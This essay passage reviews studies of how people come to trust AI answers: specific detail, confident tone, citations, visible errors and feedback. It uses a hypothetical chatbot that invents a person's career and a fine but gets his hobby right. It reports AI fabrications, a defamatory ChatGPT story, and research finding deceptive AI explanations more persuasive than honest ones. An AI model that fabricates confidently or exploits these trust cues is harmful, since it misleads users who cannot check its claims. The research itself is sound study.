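*Super-Intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that resembles Forer's, with AI as one of the supposed sources. The researchers recruited 300 people online and analysed data from the 238 who finished and passed the attention checks. Participants gave their date, hour and place of birth, took a short personality test, and played an investment game in which they divided $10,000 of pretend money among high-, medium- and low-risk options over ten rounds.

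They then read three predictions about how they would invest in future. One supposedly came from astrology, one from the personality test, and one from an AI model that had analysed their play. The researchers had prepared the predictions in advance, and nothing the participants did affected them. Half the participants read in all three predictions that they were rational investors who would do better than average. The other half read that they were impulsive and would do worse. Everyone rated each prediction from 1 to 7 for validity (whether it was convincing and accurate), personalisation, reliability and usefulness.

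Lee and colleagues concluded that people generally found the predictions convincing, and reported a validity score of 5.10 out of 7. That figure is the baseline of a statistical model, an estimate of the rating from women with a bachelor's degree who had received a positive prediction attributed to AI. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024), a thesis based on the same participants, gives the actual averages, which appear to combine the three sources. Validity averaged 4.89 among people who received positive predictions and 3.70 among those who received negative ones. Since the middle of the scale is 4, people leaned towards believing good news about themselves and slightly towards disbelieving bad news.

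The supposed source of a prediction affected ratings less than whether the message was negative. With other factors held constant, participants rated the validity of astrological predictions 0.66 points lower than that of AI predictions, and ratings for AI and the personality test did not differ significantly. A negative message lowered the rating by 1.19 points, whichever source it came from. The invented fine in Anna's case is also bad news, but it is about Reyle, so Anna lacks the motive people have to reject unflattering claims about themselves.

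The researchers also found that people with stronger paranormal beliefs rated the AI predictions as more valid, as did people with a more favourable attitude to AI. In both cases, a score one standard deviation higher (a typical gap between a participant and the average) went with a rating about 0.4 points higher. The paranormal scale included belief in God and in heaven and hell, so high scorers were not necessarily superstitious in the everyday sense. Scores for analytical thinking made no significant difference, which is consistent with Hyman's view that intelligence offers little protection.

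People who believed the astrological prediction were also more likely to believe the AI one. Lee and colleagues interpret this as a sign of "rational superstition", meaning that people trust AI by intuition instead of by weighing evidence. A simpler explanation may be that the predictions were so similar. In the published examples, the three predictions open differently, one with the Moon and Saturn and another with "clicks, likes, and digital whispers", but then continue in almost the same words. Someone who already thought of herself as a rational investor had a good reason to agree with all three.

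None of the predictions contained a striking detail, and nobody received a genuine prediction for comparison. The experiment shows that people will accept a general, flattering statement from an AI system that has supposedly studied them, but not that they would have believed anything else it told them.

### True statements joined to false ones

This view is right about Anna only if a correct statement makes people more likely to believe a different statement that is false. Forer's students and Lee and colleagues' participants judged statements about themselves, many of which were true or at least flattering. A limited search found no study that tested how a striking detail affects AI users' belief in the false claims around it.

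The closest experiments involve social media posts. *The Half-Truth Effect and Its Implications for Sustainability* (2022) reports two, with 287 and 425 participants. The researchers first had students rate 61 statements and kept those that people correctly recognised as true or false. They then joined these in pairs with the word "therefore". One post started with the true claim that sustainable practices may be costly for businesses, and concluded that sustainability means choosing the environment over people. Other participants saw the same two claims in the opposite order, or posts in which both claims were true or both were false. Each participant read one post and rated how truthful and honest it was.

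In the first experiment, participants rated posts that began with a true claim as more truthful than posts that began with a false one. Whether the opening was true or false, the truth of the conclusion did not significantly change the rating. The researchers suggest that a true opening makes the writer seem credible and puts readers in a mood to agree, and that this attitude carries over to the next claim.

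The second experiment used claims about genetically modified food and showed the same pattern, but only in some people. Participants also rated the profundity of grand but meaningless sentences, such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty". The order of the claims affected initial ratings only among the participants least impressed by such sentences. The others rated all the posts as about equally truthful. If a true opening does make people trust what follows, it may most affect those who pay attention to whether it is true, rather than the most gullible.

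According to the study's summary, people believe a false claim more when a true one comes before it, but the researchers asked only about the post as a whole. A participant who judged the post mainly by its first half would have given the same ratings without believing the second half. The true claims were also ordinary facts about business and farming, so nobody would have been surprised that the writer knew them.

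The order of the claims also makes the result harder to apply to Anna, whose answer begins with the false claims and mentions the accordions last. In these experiments, a true ending did little to help a post that opened with a false claim. But the participants could usually tell that the opening was false, whereas Anna had no reason to doubt that Reyle was an engineer from Graz.

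## The view that specific and confident wording persuades, right or wrong

Suppose Anna forwards the chatbot's answer to Ben, a colleague who has never met Reyle. Ben doesn't know whether Reyle restores accordions, so that detail isn't a hit for him. If hits earn trust, Anna should believe the claim about the fine more firmly than Ben does. A rival explanation predicts that Ben will believe it just as firmly, because people respond to how specific, long and confident an answer is. On this view, the two bridges, the year of the floods and the accordions all make the answer sound as if someone had looked Reyle up, and antique barometers would have worked as well as accordions.

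Each extra detail in an answer is another claim that could be wrong. If each of the six claims in Anna's answer had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be 53%. It makes some sense to be impressed by detail from a person, since a liar has to think details up and risks being caught out on them, but a language model produces an invented detail as easily as a vague phrase. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that models mimic experts through citations, orderly structure and an assertive tone, and that users can mistake this polish for reliability.

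### Trivial details in the courtroom

The best-known experiments on this question used mock juries. In *Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments*, Bell and Loftus (1988) had people read about court cases with conflicting eyewitness testimony. In a civil case about a car that hit a pedestrian, the amount of detail on each side affected which witnesses the jurors believed and how they divided the blame. In a robbery and murder case, the amount of detail in the prosecution witness's account affected their judgments of guilt. Some jurors explained that the witness who gave more detail must have remembered both the trivial details and the culprit better.

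Bell's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* describes two more experiments that Bell and Loftus published in 1989. One varied what a prosecution witness said about the items a customer had dropped in a shop before the crime. These details had nothing to do with the crime but still influenced judgments of guilt.

In the other experiment, a prosecution witness identified the defendant and a defence witness said that the defendant was not the culprit. The defence witness recalled the culprit dropping either "a few store items" or "a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi". In some versions, a lawyer asked the prosecution witness about the items, and she said she could not remember them. Among students who read those versions, 47% voted guilty after the vague testimony and 6% after the detailed testimony. When nobody asked the prosecution witness about the items, the detail made no significant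 difference to the verdicts.

This pattern suggests that the students were comparing the witnesses' memories. They seem to have reasoned that a witness who remembers the sweets probably remembers the face too, and they did rate the defence witness's memory for the face as better when the testimony was detailed. That inference is shaky, because Bell cites a 1981 study by Gary Wells and Michael Leippe in which people who identified the culprit correctly were less accurate about peripheral details, perhaps because they had been looking at the culprit's face.

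The students could not check what the culprit dropped, so the Milk Duds were not a hit, but they still had a large effect. Anna might similarly take the accordions and the bridges as signs of a thorough search, and so believe the claim about the fine. But she has only one source, and in this experiment the detail mattered only when a rival witness admitted ignorance. The closer parallel is a user who asks two chatbots the same question. If one replies that it has no information about Reyle and the other supplies the accordions and the fine, the honest one looks less competent.

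Later studies often failed to find the effect. Bell reports that he and J. B. Jones tested in 1994 whether minor details make a person seem more honest, and found no significant effect in four studies. That is compatible with the explanation about memory, since a witness can seem to have a good memory without seeming any more honest. *The Influence of Perceived Memory and Perceived Confidence of Eyewitnesses*, a master's thesis (Jones, 1994), is harder to reconcile with that explanation. Jones varied the amount of trivial detail, how good the witness's memory was and how confident the witness seemed. Trivial detail had no detectable effect on judgments of guilt, or on how accurate, competent or consistent the witness seemed. This may be because the jurors already had information about the witness's memory and did not need to infer it from the details.

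The effect of detail may also depend on how suspicious the reader is. *The impact of a statement* (Freedman, Adam and colleagues, 1996) reports three studies in which more detail generally gave a statement more influence when the speaker's honesty was not in question. When the speaker might have been lying, a moderate amount of detail had the most influence. A chatbot user who treats the system as a reference book has little reason to be suspicious, while one who has already been embarrassed by a fabrication may distrust a very detailed answer.

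### What models know and what people think they know

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested similar ideas with real AI answers. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, along with a model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. Some participants saw multiple-choice questions, from high-school to professional level, and others saw trivia. The researchers also extracted the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigned internally to its answer, which participants never saw. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all now far behind the best systems.

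In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' unedited explanations. They tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, particularly on the multiple-choice questions. Across the experiments with GPT-3.5, people's estimates of its accuracy were off by about 29 percentage points on average, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better. The choice of questions probably exaggerates this error. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-3.5 answered only 55% correctly, and anyone who expected its usual performance would have guessed too high.

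That problem matters less for the study's other measure, which is how well people told right answers from wrong ones. It is calculated as how often a person gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. Participants scored 59% or 60%, depending on the model, while the models' own confidence scored between 75% and 78%. The models' confidence therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but very little of it reached the reader.

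The second experiment, with 179 people, presented the models' answers in nine ways. Each answer opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came with a long explanation, a short one or none. GPT-3.5's long explanations typically had 115 words and its short ones 34. People's estimates rose with each step up in stated certainty. They also rose with length, although length did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants scored 54% on this with long explanations and 57% with none, which is not a meaningful difference.

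Steyvers and colleagues concluded that people were reading superficially and using length as a cue. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, observed something similar in people evaluating chatbot answers. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and let well-written wrong answers pass.

Length may not fully account for the result, however. One question was about two carts that collide and stick together, and the model's explanation mentioned that velocity includes speed and direction. That is true whether or not the model chose the right answer, and a participant who remembered it from school would have found a hit. Longer explanations have room for more such statements. The experiment did not separate the effect of length from the effect of recognising true statements, so its result fits both the view that hits earn trust and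 the view that wording does.

The researchers also looked at wording that matched the model's confidence, using data from the second experiment rather than running a new one. They kept only the estimates for which the wording happened to fit, such as "I am not sure" on a question where the model's confidence was low. These estimates were closer to the model's real accuracy than those in the first experiment, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

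Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because most of them knew too little about the subjects. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. An honest warning, in words or as a percentage, might be more useful to Anna, because she can decide not to believe the account of Reyle's career she has been given without having to come up with a better one.

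### Detail and tone

Detail and confidence tend to come together in everyday answers. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues varied them separately in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025). Their 304 participants rated their belief in a claim from 0 to 100, read an AI response, and rated the claim again. Half of the claims were factual and half were opinions. A detailed response had at least two sources, two facts and two statistics, while a sparse one had one source, one fact and at most one statistic. The tone was hedged ("I'm not sure"), neutral, or emphatic ("undoubtedly").

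Detail moved people's beliefs an estimated 3.7 points further towards the AI's position and made them more likely to change sides. The effect of tone was less clear. Beliefs moved by an average of 10.6 points after hedged responses, 15.6 after neutral ones and 13.2 after emphatic ones, and emphatic responses were no more likely than hedged ones to make people change sides.

More confident wording is therefore not always more persuasive. Steyvers and colleagues found that participants trusted "I am sure" more than "I am somewhat sure", but "somewhat sure" is a hedge. Both results fit a simpler rule, that hedging weakens an answer and emphasis adds little to a plain statement. Chatbots usually produce plain statements. Wu and colleagues noticed that the model they used left out words like "might" and "possibly" unless asked to include them. Anna's answer is in this style, and she may be especially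 easy to influence, because beliefs changed most among people who started with only a weak opinion.

If confident, specific wording were enough to persuade people, an explanation with no content would work as well as a real one. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews experiments with these "placebic" explanations, and their results conflict. In one, empty explanations made people much more likely to agree with an AI classifier. In another, empty explanations increased trust only when people thought a human, rather than a machine, had written them.

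Research on explanations with real content is also mixed. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged more AI answers correct when the answers came with an explanation. When the explanation gave only points in the answer's favour, an especially large share of the answers they accepted were wrong. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), raters' average confidence in their wrong judgments rose from 3.46 to 3.90 when they had the fullest AI-written explanations, but their confidence also became a slightly better guide to whether they were right. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared four explanation conditions and found no evidence that they substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

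### Whether a false detail works as well as a true one

If specific and confident wording is enough to persuade, a false detail should raise belief as much as a true one until somebody checks it. This prediction separates the two views most clearly, but none of these experiments isolates it. Wu and colleagues could not test it because their AI was always right about the facts.

The closest test of this view with a chatbot used citations. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people each ask any ten questions. Participants received ChatGPT's answers, cut to three sentences, with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations to relevant web pages, while others got random citations taken from the answers to other people's questions. All participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

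Answers with citations earned more trust than answers without, and one citation raised trust as much as five. The researchers report that even random citations raised trust, though less than valid ones did. Each citation appeared as a number, and readers had to move the mouse over it to see the address. Those who didn't do this saw the same thing whether the citation was valid or random, so the lower trust in random citations must have come from readers who did look, or from chance differences between the groups. Readers looked at the citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, about 10%. When they looked at random ones, their average trust rating for the answer was 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations.

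False citations thus seem to have persuaded participants until they checked them. But participants chose which citations to check, and they may have picked answers they already doubted. A citation number also differs from a detail like the accordions because it implies that evidence exists but contains no information about the subject, so no reader could recognise it as true at a glance.

Danry and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, compared whole explanations. Those that presented false claims as true, or true claims as false, were more persuasive than accurate ones. But the misleading explanations also argued for the opposite conclusion, so the two kinds differed in much more than the truth of one detail.

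*Catch Me if You Search* (2025) used material closer to what is needed. A language model rewrote genuine answers so that a minor but important detail was wrong, while keeping them believable and two to three sentences long. Researchers can then compare belief in a true answer with belief in a slightly false one. To test Anna's case, they would have to put the true or altered detail next to a separate false claim, such as the fine, and measure belief in that claim. None of the experiments described here did so.

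The evidence is better on what happens once somebody finds a mistake. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues had people judge a confident and an unconfident witness to a car accident. According to the British Psychological Society, people found the confident witness more credible at first, but found the unconfident one more credible after learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney explain that people treat a person's confidence as a sign of accuracy until they get evidence of whether it is justified.

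Mistakes about trivial matters can also reduce trust. Berman, Narby and Cutler (1995), in *Effects of Inconsistent Eyewitness Statements on Mock-Jurors' Evaluations of the Eyewitness*, found that witnesses who contradicted themselves lost credibility even when the contradiction was about a peripheral detail. A specific answer therefore gives a knowledgeable reader such as Reyle more chances to notice an error, but it gives Anna and Ben no chance to do so.

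## The view that users notice errors and lower their trust

Reyle would react to the chatbot's answer very differently from Anna or Ben. He would find five mistakes in six claims, and would hardly forgive them because the system got his hobby right. Research on human-automation trust suggests that people in general notice when a system is wrong, and that an error lowers their trust more than a correct answer raises it. A system that often fabricates would therefore soon lose its users' trust, and striking details would do little lasting harm. But in the main experiments behind this view, participants could see whether the system had been right, and Anna has no way of finding out.

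### Why errors may outweigh successes

According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), studies going back to the early 1990s found that people's trust in automation rose after it worked and fell after it failed, and that failures had the larger influence. Those studies included few failures, which may have made each one stand out.

In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) had students look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain, with help from an automated aid. The students expected the aid to be reliable. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless they had learned why it might err. An explanation made them trust the aid and rely on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted. Their trust therefore depended on more than the number of errors, since an explanation could prevent much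 of the loss. A psychic's modest opening remarks and a chatbot's standing warning about mistakes may work in the same way.

The best-known experiments came a decade later, in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). The paper's title is its name for people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a statistical formula that forecasts better. In the first of five studies, 361 people acted as admissions officers at a business school. They used information such as test scores and interview quality to predict how well past students had done compared with their classmates, on a scale from 0 to 100. Some participants first saw a statistical model's predictions for 15 students, each followed by the true result. Others saw how their own predictions turned out, saw both, or skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a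 bonus of up to $10.

The model did better than the participants in all five studies, but people who had seen its results were less likely to bet on it. Those who had seen both the model's and the human's results were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them had seen it beat the human. The pattern was the same in an easier task about airline passengers, where the human errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Seeing the model's results lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this, while seeing the human's results lowered confidence in the human in only one.

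These experiments show that visible errors reduce trust, but not that one failure outweighs one success, because participants saw so few successes. In the first study, judging by the bonuses it would have earned, the model came within five points of the true result only about 18% of the time. Participants were that close about 14% of the time. People who had not seen the model's results estimated its rate at about 47%, while those who had seen only the model's results estimated 28%. Seeing the errors made people's estimates of the model more accurate but their choices worse, because they didn't lower their opinion of themselves to match.

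A more recent experiment comes closer to chatbots, though its AI system was simulated. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed people 60 questions with invented premises, so that nobody could know or look up the answers. Each AI answer came with a confidence score. Participants decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then learned the truth. The comparison group saw useful scores throughout. Another group saw ten answers with useful scores, then five wrong answers with scores of at least 70%, then 45 more with useful scores.

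The five confidently wrong answers had a lasting effect. Bets averaged about 5 cents in that group and 7 cents in the comparison group, and participants were right about the AI's answers 78% of the time instead of 89%. In a further test, bets were no higher in the last 20 questions than in the ones before. Three confidently wrong answers were enough to reduce bets significantly, but one was not. Wrong answers in one subject also lowered bets in another. After wrong answers on mathematics, for example, people bet less on trivia, although the drop was only a little over half as large.

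Participants bet on their own verdicts, including verdicts that the AI was wrong. A smaller bet therefore means the participant had less faith in the confidence score as a guide, not necessarily that they believed fewer answers. Even so, the result shows that confident wording has limited power, because people stopped taking the system's confidence at face value after a few bad experiences, as mock jurors did with a confident witness who turned out to be mistaken.

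### Rare errors and unrewarded successes

Even if an error lowers trust more than a success raises it, trust can grow when errors are rare. Suppose an error lowers trust 1.5 times as much as a success raises it. A system that is right nine times in ten then gains nine units of trust for every 1.5 it loses. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) used this ratio in a computer model, and at 90% reliability the total losses of trust were 13% of the total gains. No people took part, so the result illustrates the arithmetic, not how people behave. But current chatbots get most of their individual claims right, so even a user who reacts strongly to errors might come to trust them more over time.

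However, an AI system's successes may do little to raise trust in it. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people plan a semester's courses with a simulated human adviser. In some versions, the adviser overlooked an invalid course and an AI assistant caught the mistake. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule. The mistake lowered trust in the adviser, but catching it did not raise trust in the AI. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), a related study of 323 people, also found that an expert's failure lowered trust in the expert and had no significant effect on trust in the AI.

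It is impressive for an AI system to spot what an expert missed, so these results are some evidence against the view that striking correct details increase trust. But participants in the course-planning study got their advice from the human and never used the AI themselves. They may have thought of it as one of the adviser's tools, as a patient might think of a doctor's thermometer.

Outside the laboratory, people report mixed reactions to errors. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, in the winter of 2024–25. Of the chatbot users, 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% said it had fallen slightly, and 31% said it had fallen a lot. These are self-reported attitudes, and users who expected errors from the start had no reason to change their trust.

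Some participants seem to have lost trust during the survey, when they saw an example of a hallucination. One, who had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts, wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust." The summaries had not changed, but the user now had a reason to doubt them. People can lower their trust only in response to errors they know about. Another participant wrote of hallucinations, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected."

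### What happens without feedback

Dietvorst and colleagues recognised this condition and expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they did not see. Jones and colleagues tested a version of the condition in four experiments published in November 2026, two of which were cited earlier as examples of the gap between trust and reliance.

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. One was whether a billiard ball or the Earth would be smoother if they were the same size. The questions were hard enough that students in a preliminary test got only 47% right. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

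In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. Each participant had initially answered two of these questions correctly and two incorrectly. In every group, the adviser agreed with the participant on two questions and disagreed on two, so participants could not judge it by how often it agreed with them. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers measured how often participants switched.

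The first two experiments differed in whether participants learned the right answer after each conversation (ground-truth feedback). With feedback, the switching rate was 61% when the AI assistant had always been wrong, 80% when it had been right twice, and 95% when it had been right four times. Without feedback, the rate was about 90% regardless of the assistant's record. The two experiments took place at different times, and the fifth question was one that the participant had felt unsure about.

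The third experiment removed both weaknesses. It randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, and its fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The assistant always argued for the wrong answer to this question, so every switch was a mistake. About half the students saw only a one-line hint giving the assistant's answer, instead of having a conversation. The table shows how often students switched on the fifth question.

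| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, students who talked to the assistant followed it far less often when its record was bad. Without feedback, they followed the bad assistant slightly more often than the good one, but the difference is not significant. If the assistant's record made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 35% of the time. The experiment therefore found no sign that people could avoid a bad adviser without feedback, but it does not show that they prefer one.

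Feedback also misled some students. Of those who knew the assistant had been right four times, two-thirds let it talk them out of a correct answer they had been almost certain of. The feedback they received was accurate, but four right answers are a small sample, and the fifth conversation was different from the rest.

### Noticing an error without distrusting the system

Students without feedback resisted some of the bad advice. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But resisting bad advice did not make them more wary of the assistant on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students felt sure enough to keep their own answers, but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

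Resistance to false advice also depended on confidence. When participants started out 90% confident, AI advisers across the four experiments were about 17 percentage points more successful with true answers than with false ones. At 50% confidence, the difference was about one point. Confidence was a poor guide to knowledge, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who considered themselves more expert in a subject were no harder to mislead about it. Anna has no prior opinion about Reyle's fine, so on these figures, whether the claim was true would make almost no difference to whether she believed it.

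Earlier studies of human advisers were more encouraging. In one from 2000, people estimated the dates of historical events and could tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback. Its researchers thought that advisers sometimes revealed their ignorance through obvious errors, such as dating the American constitution to 1450. A wrong answer to a two-option question gives no such clue, and an AI assistant can argue for it fluently. Users may notice a chatbot's errors when they look unreasonable but miss plausible ones, such as a false claim that someone was an engineer who worked on bridges.

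Even when people become more sceptical, they may not act on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) is an interface that shows the evidence for each claim in an AI answer about research papers. In a small test, participants said they trusted the AI less with *PaperTrail* than with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on the AI did not change significantly.

In ordinary use, people rarely get the kind of feedback that worked in these experiments. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly consult AI systems about things they don't know. The results of financial or career advice may take years to appear, and they depend on many other things too. Some historical and political questions never get a settled answer. Practice questions with known answers could supply some feedback, but Anna would still not know whether Reyle had paid a fine.

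### Hints and human advisers

Some students saw only hints, which contained no argument, flattery or explanation. Across all conditions, students switched after 17% of hints and 42% of conversations. When students received feedback, the assistant's record mattered for hints too, and the researchers found no significant difference between hints and conversations in how much it mattered. On a secondary measure, the change in students' confidence, the record mattered more in conversations, but this result was only just significant. The simplest explanation is that feedback taught students how far to rely on the assistant, and that conversation separately made its answers more persuasive.

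In the first four rounds, without feedback, students who received hints were no more likely to adopt true hints than false ones. Students who talked to the assistant did better, perhaps because a false position is harder to defend under questioning. The assistant occasionally gave up its position altogether. One question was about when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would reach half its day-ten size. When the assistant had to argue for day five instead of the correct answer, day nine, it gave up 54% of the time.

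The fourth experiment compared an AI adviser with human ones. The researchers recruited American adults online and paired some of them, with one person trying to persuade the other. Other participants talked to GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. Everyone received feedback, and the advisers were right in either all or half of the first four conversations. In the final conversation, 90% of participants switched to the AI's answer if it had been right in all the earlier ones, and 55% did if it had been right in only half. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, not a significant difference.

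Mistakes therefore reduced the AI's influence much more than a human adviser's, as expected from research on algorithm aversion. But the AI was much more persuasive to begin with. In the first conversation, participants who disagreed with their adviser switched 83% of the time when the adviser was an AI and 50% of the time when it was a human. Even after being wrong half the time, the AI was about as persuasive as a human who had made no mistakes. So people can still rely heavily on an AI that makes many errors, even when those errors have sharply reduced its influence.

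The human advisers were ordinary participants defending an answer the researchers had given them, so the comparison doesn't apply to experts. When defending a true answer, they made a false statement in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. Their messages were also about a quarter as long as the AI's, which may have mattered if people use length as a cue, as Steyvers and colleagues found they do.

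### Whether trust is gained or only lost

If each hit builds trust, people should start out wary of a new system and rely on it more as it proves itself. In the fourth experiment, reliance on the AI started at 83% and reached 90% after four correct answers, but the rise was not significant. In the second experiment, where nobody received feedback, reliance did not change systematically from one conversation to the next. Jones and colleagues concluded that trust in AI systems starts high and that people lose it when they learn about errors, rather than gaining it from successes. If they are right, Anna may have been ready to believe the claim about the fine before she saw the accordions.

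That counts against a simple version of the view that correct answers build trust, but the evidence is mixed. A switching rate that starts at 83% has little room to rise. The starting rate was also inflated, because the advice in the first conversation was usually true, whereas the advice in the last was true only half the time. When the researchers compared conversations in which true and false advice were equally likely, a perfect record raised switching from 74% to 90%. This result was exploratory, and it was not statistically significant when they used a different starting rate.

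In the third experiment, students were almost certain of their answers, so trust had much more room to grow. An assistant that had been right four times persuaded 67% of the students who had received feedback on its answers, compared with 38% of those who had not. Jones and colleagues did not test this comparison, but with about 50 students in each group, chance would not easily produce a difference this large. Successes seem to have increased reliance when people knew about them and did not already rely heavily on the assistant.

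Anna recognised the detail about the accordions as correct as soon as she read it, which amounted to feedback on that one claim, but she may never learn whether the other five are correct. Participants in the experiments with feedback learned the right answer every time, so they found out about failures as well as successes. None of these experiments gave feedback only on correct answers, which is closer to the situation that a striking detail creates.

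### Errors within a single answer

In all these experiments, accuracy varied from one answer or forecast to the next. A participant who learned that the assistant was wrong about the billiard ball could be more careful about the sourdough. By contrast, someone who finds an error within a paragraph has to decide how much to doubt the sentences around it. Distrust did spread from mathematics to trivia, which suggests that one error can make people doubt other claims, but those were separate questions and participants knew about the first error.

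The conversations in the fourth experiment did include some mixed answers by accident. GPT-5 made a false statement in 23 conversations in which it was defending the true answer, and most of these contained a single wrong detail in an otherwise correct argument. Eleven of the conversations involved the billiard ball. In one, GPT-5 gave the height of Mount Everest on a ball that size as about 0.15 millimetres, but the correct figure is about 0.04. Participants then received feedback that the model's answer was correct, which gave them no reason to doubt that detail, and the researchers did not ask whether they believed it.

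## The view that a correct detail is real evidence

Anna isn't necessarily making a mistake if the accordions make her readier to believe the rest of the answer. People who get hard questions right usually know more than people who get them wrong, which is why a patient goes back to the doctor who solved a difficult case. Slate Star Codex's blog post *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015) takes this idea to a half-joking extreme. It suggests that people who want to know which economists are right, without learning economics, look for those who believed in an early settlement of the Americas when that was a fringe theory, and invest where they advise. If general reasoning ability exists, people who could tell good claims from bad in archaeology should be able to do the same in economics.

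Similar reasoning applies to the chatbot. A system that had found a page about Reyle could easily mention accordions, while one inventing a profile would probably have given him a more common hobby. The accordions are therefore some evidence that the system had real information, in which case the claim about the fine is more likely to be true.

### How much one hit is worth

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Under Bayes' rule, the odds after the observation are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If two hypotheses seem equally likely (odds of 1 to 1) and an observation is three times as probable under one of them, the odds for that hypothesis become 3 to 1.

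Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot's answer about a person is either grounded, meaning the system had real information about the person, or ungrounded, meaning it was mostly guessing. In a grounded answer 90% of the claims are right, and in an ungrounded one 30% are. Anna cannot tell which kind she has and thinks the two equally likely, so any claim she hasn't checked is 60% likely to be true, the average of 90% and 30%.

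Anna now checks one striking detail, of a kind that a grounded answer gets right 90% of the time and an ungrounded one 5% of the time, and finds that it is correct. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 5, or 18, so the odds that the answer is grounded rise from even to 18 to 1, a probability of about 95%. Grounded answers get 90% of their claims right and ungrounded ones 30%. Weighting those rates by the 95% and 5% chances gives an unchecked claim about an 87% probability of being true. One correct detail has justified a rise of 27 percentage points in Anna's belief in a claim she has not checked.

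By the same reasoning, a wrong detail should lower her trust. If the detail had been wrong, the probability that the answer was grounded would have fallen to about 10%, and the probability that an unchecked claim was true would have fallen to 36%. Weighted by how often each outcome occurs, the 87% after a correct detail and the 36% after a wrong one average to the 60% she started with. A reader who gains trust from correct details but excuses wrong ones will therefore end up trusting too much, even if she never overrates a correct detail.

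A correct detail is such strong evidence only because it was hard to guess. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in which a reliable source always reports the truth and an unreliable one answers as if by tossing a coin. A correct answer to a yes-or-no question then has a likelihood ratio of only 2, because an unreliable source is right half the time. In Anna's case, a ratio of 2 would raise an unchecked claim from 60% to 70%. There are far more than two possible hobbies, so an unreliable source is much less likely to name the right one by chance.

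In the same model, a claim can also count against its source before anyone has checked it. If a stranger says that the Earth is flat, the stranger is more likely to be unreliable. Collins and colleagues found that people do revise their opinion of a source according to how expected its claims are. One unexpected claim they used was that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough. The same reasoning applies to ChatGPT's story about Holmen, the Norwegian it falsely called a murderer. ChatGPT claimed that the murders had shocked the nation, so a Norwegian who had never heard of them had reason to doubt the story, even after recognising Holmen's home town.

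### What a leak does to the calculation

Suppose Anna had mentioned the accordions to the chatbot earlier in the conversation. An ungrounded answer could then repeat them as easily as a grounded one, and would also get the detail right 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 90, or 1, so the probability that the unchecked claim is true stays at 60%. If Anna has forgotten her message, she will still arrive at 87%. Her logic is sound, but she underestimates how often an ungrounded answer would get the detail right, so she trusts the claim about 27 points too much.

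She may instead only suspect a leak. The table shows what she should believe after the same hit, depending on how likely she thinks it is that the detail was available even to an ungrounded answer.

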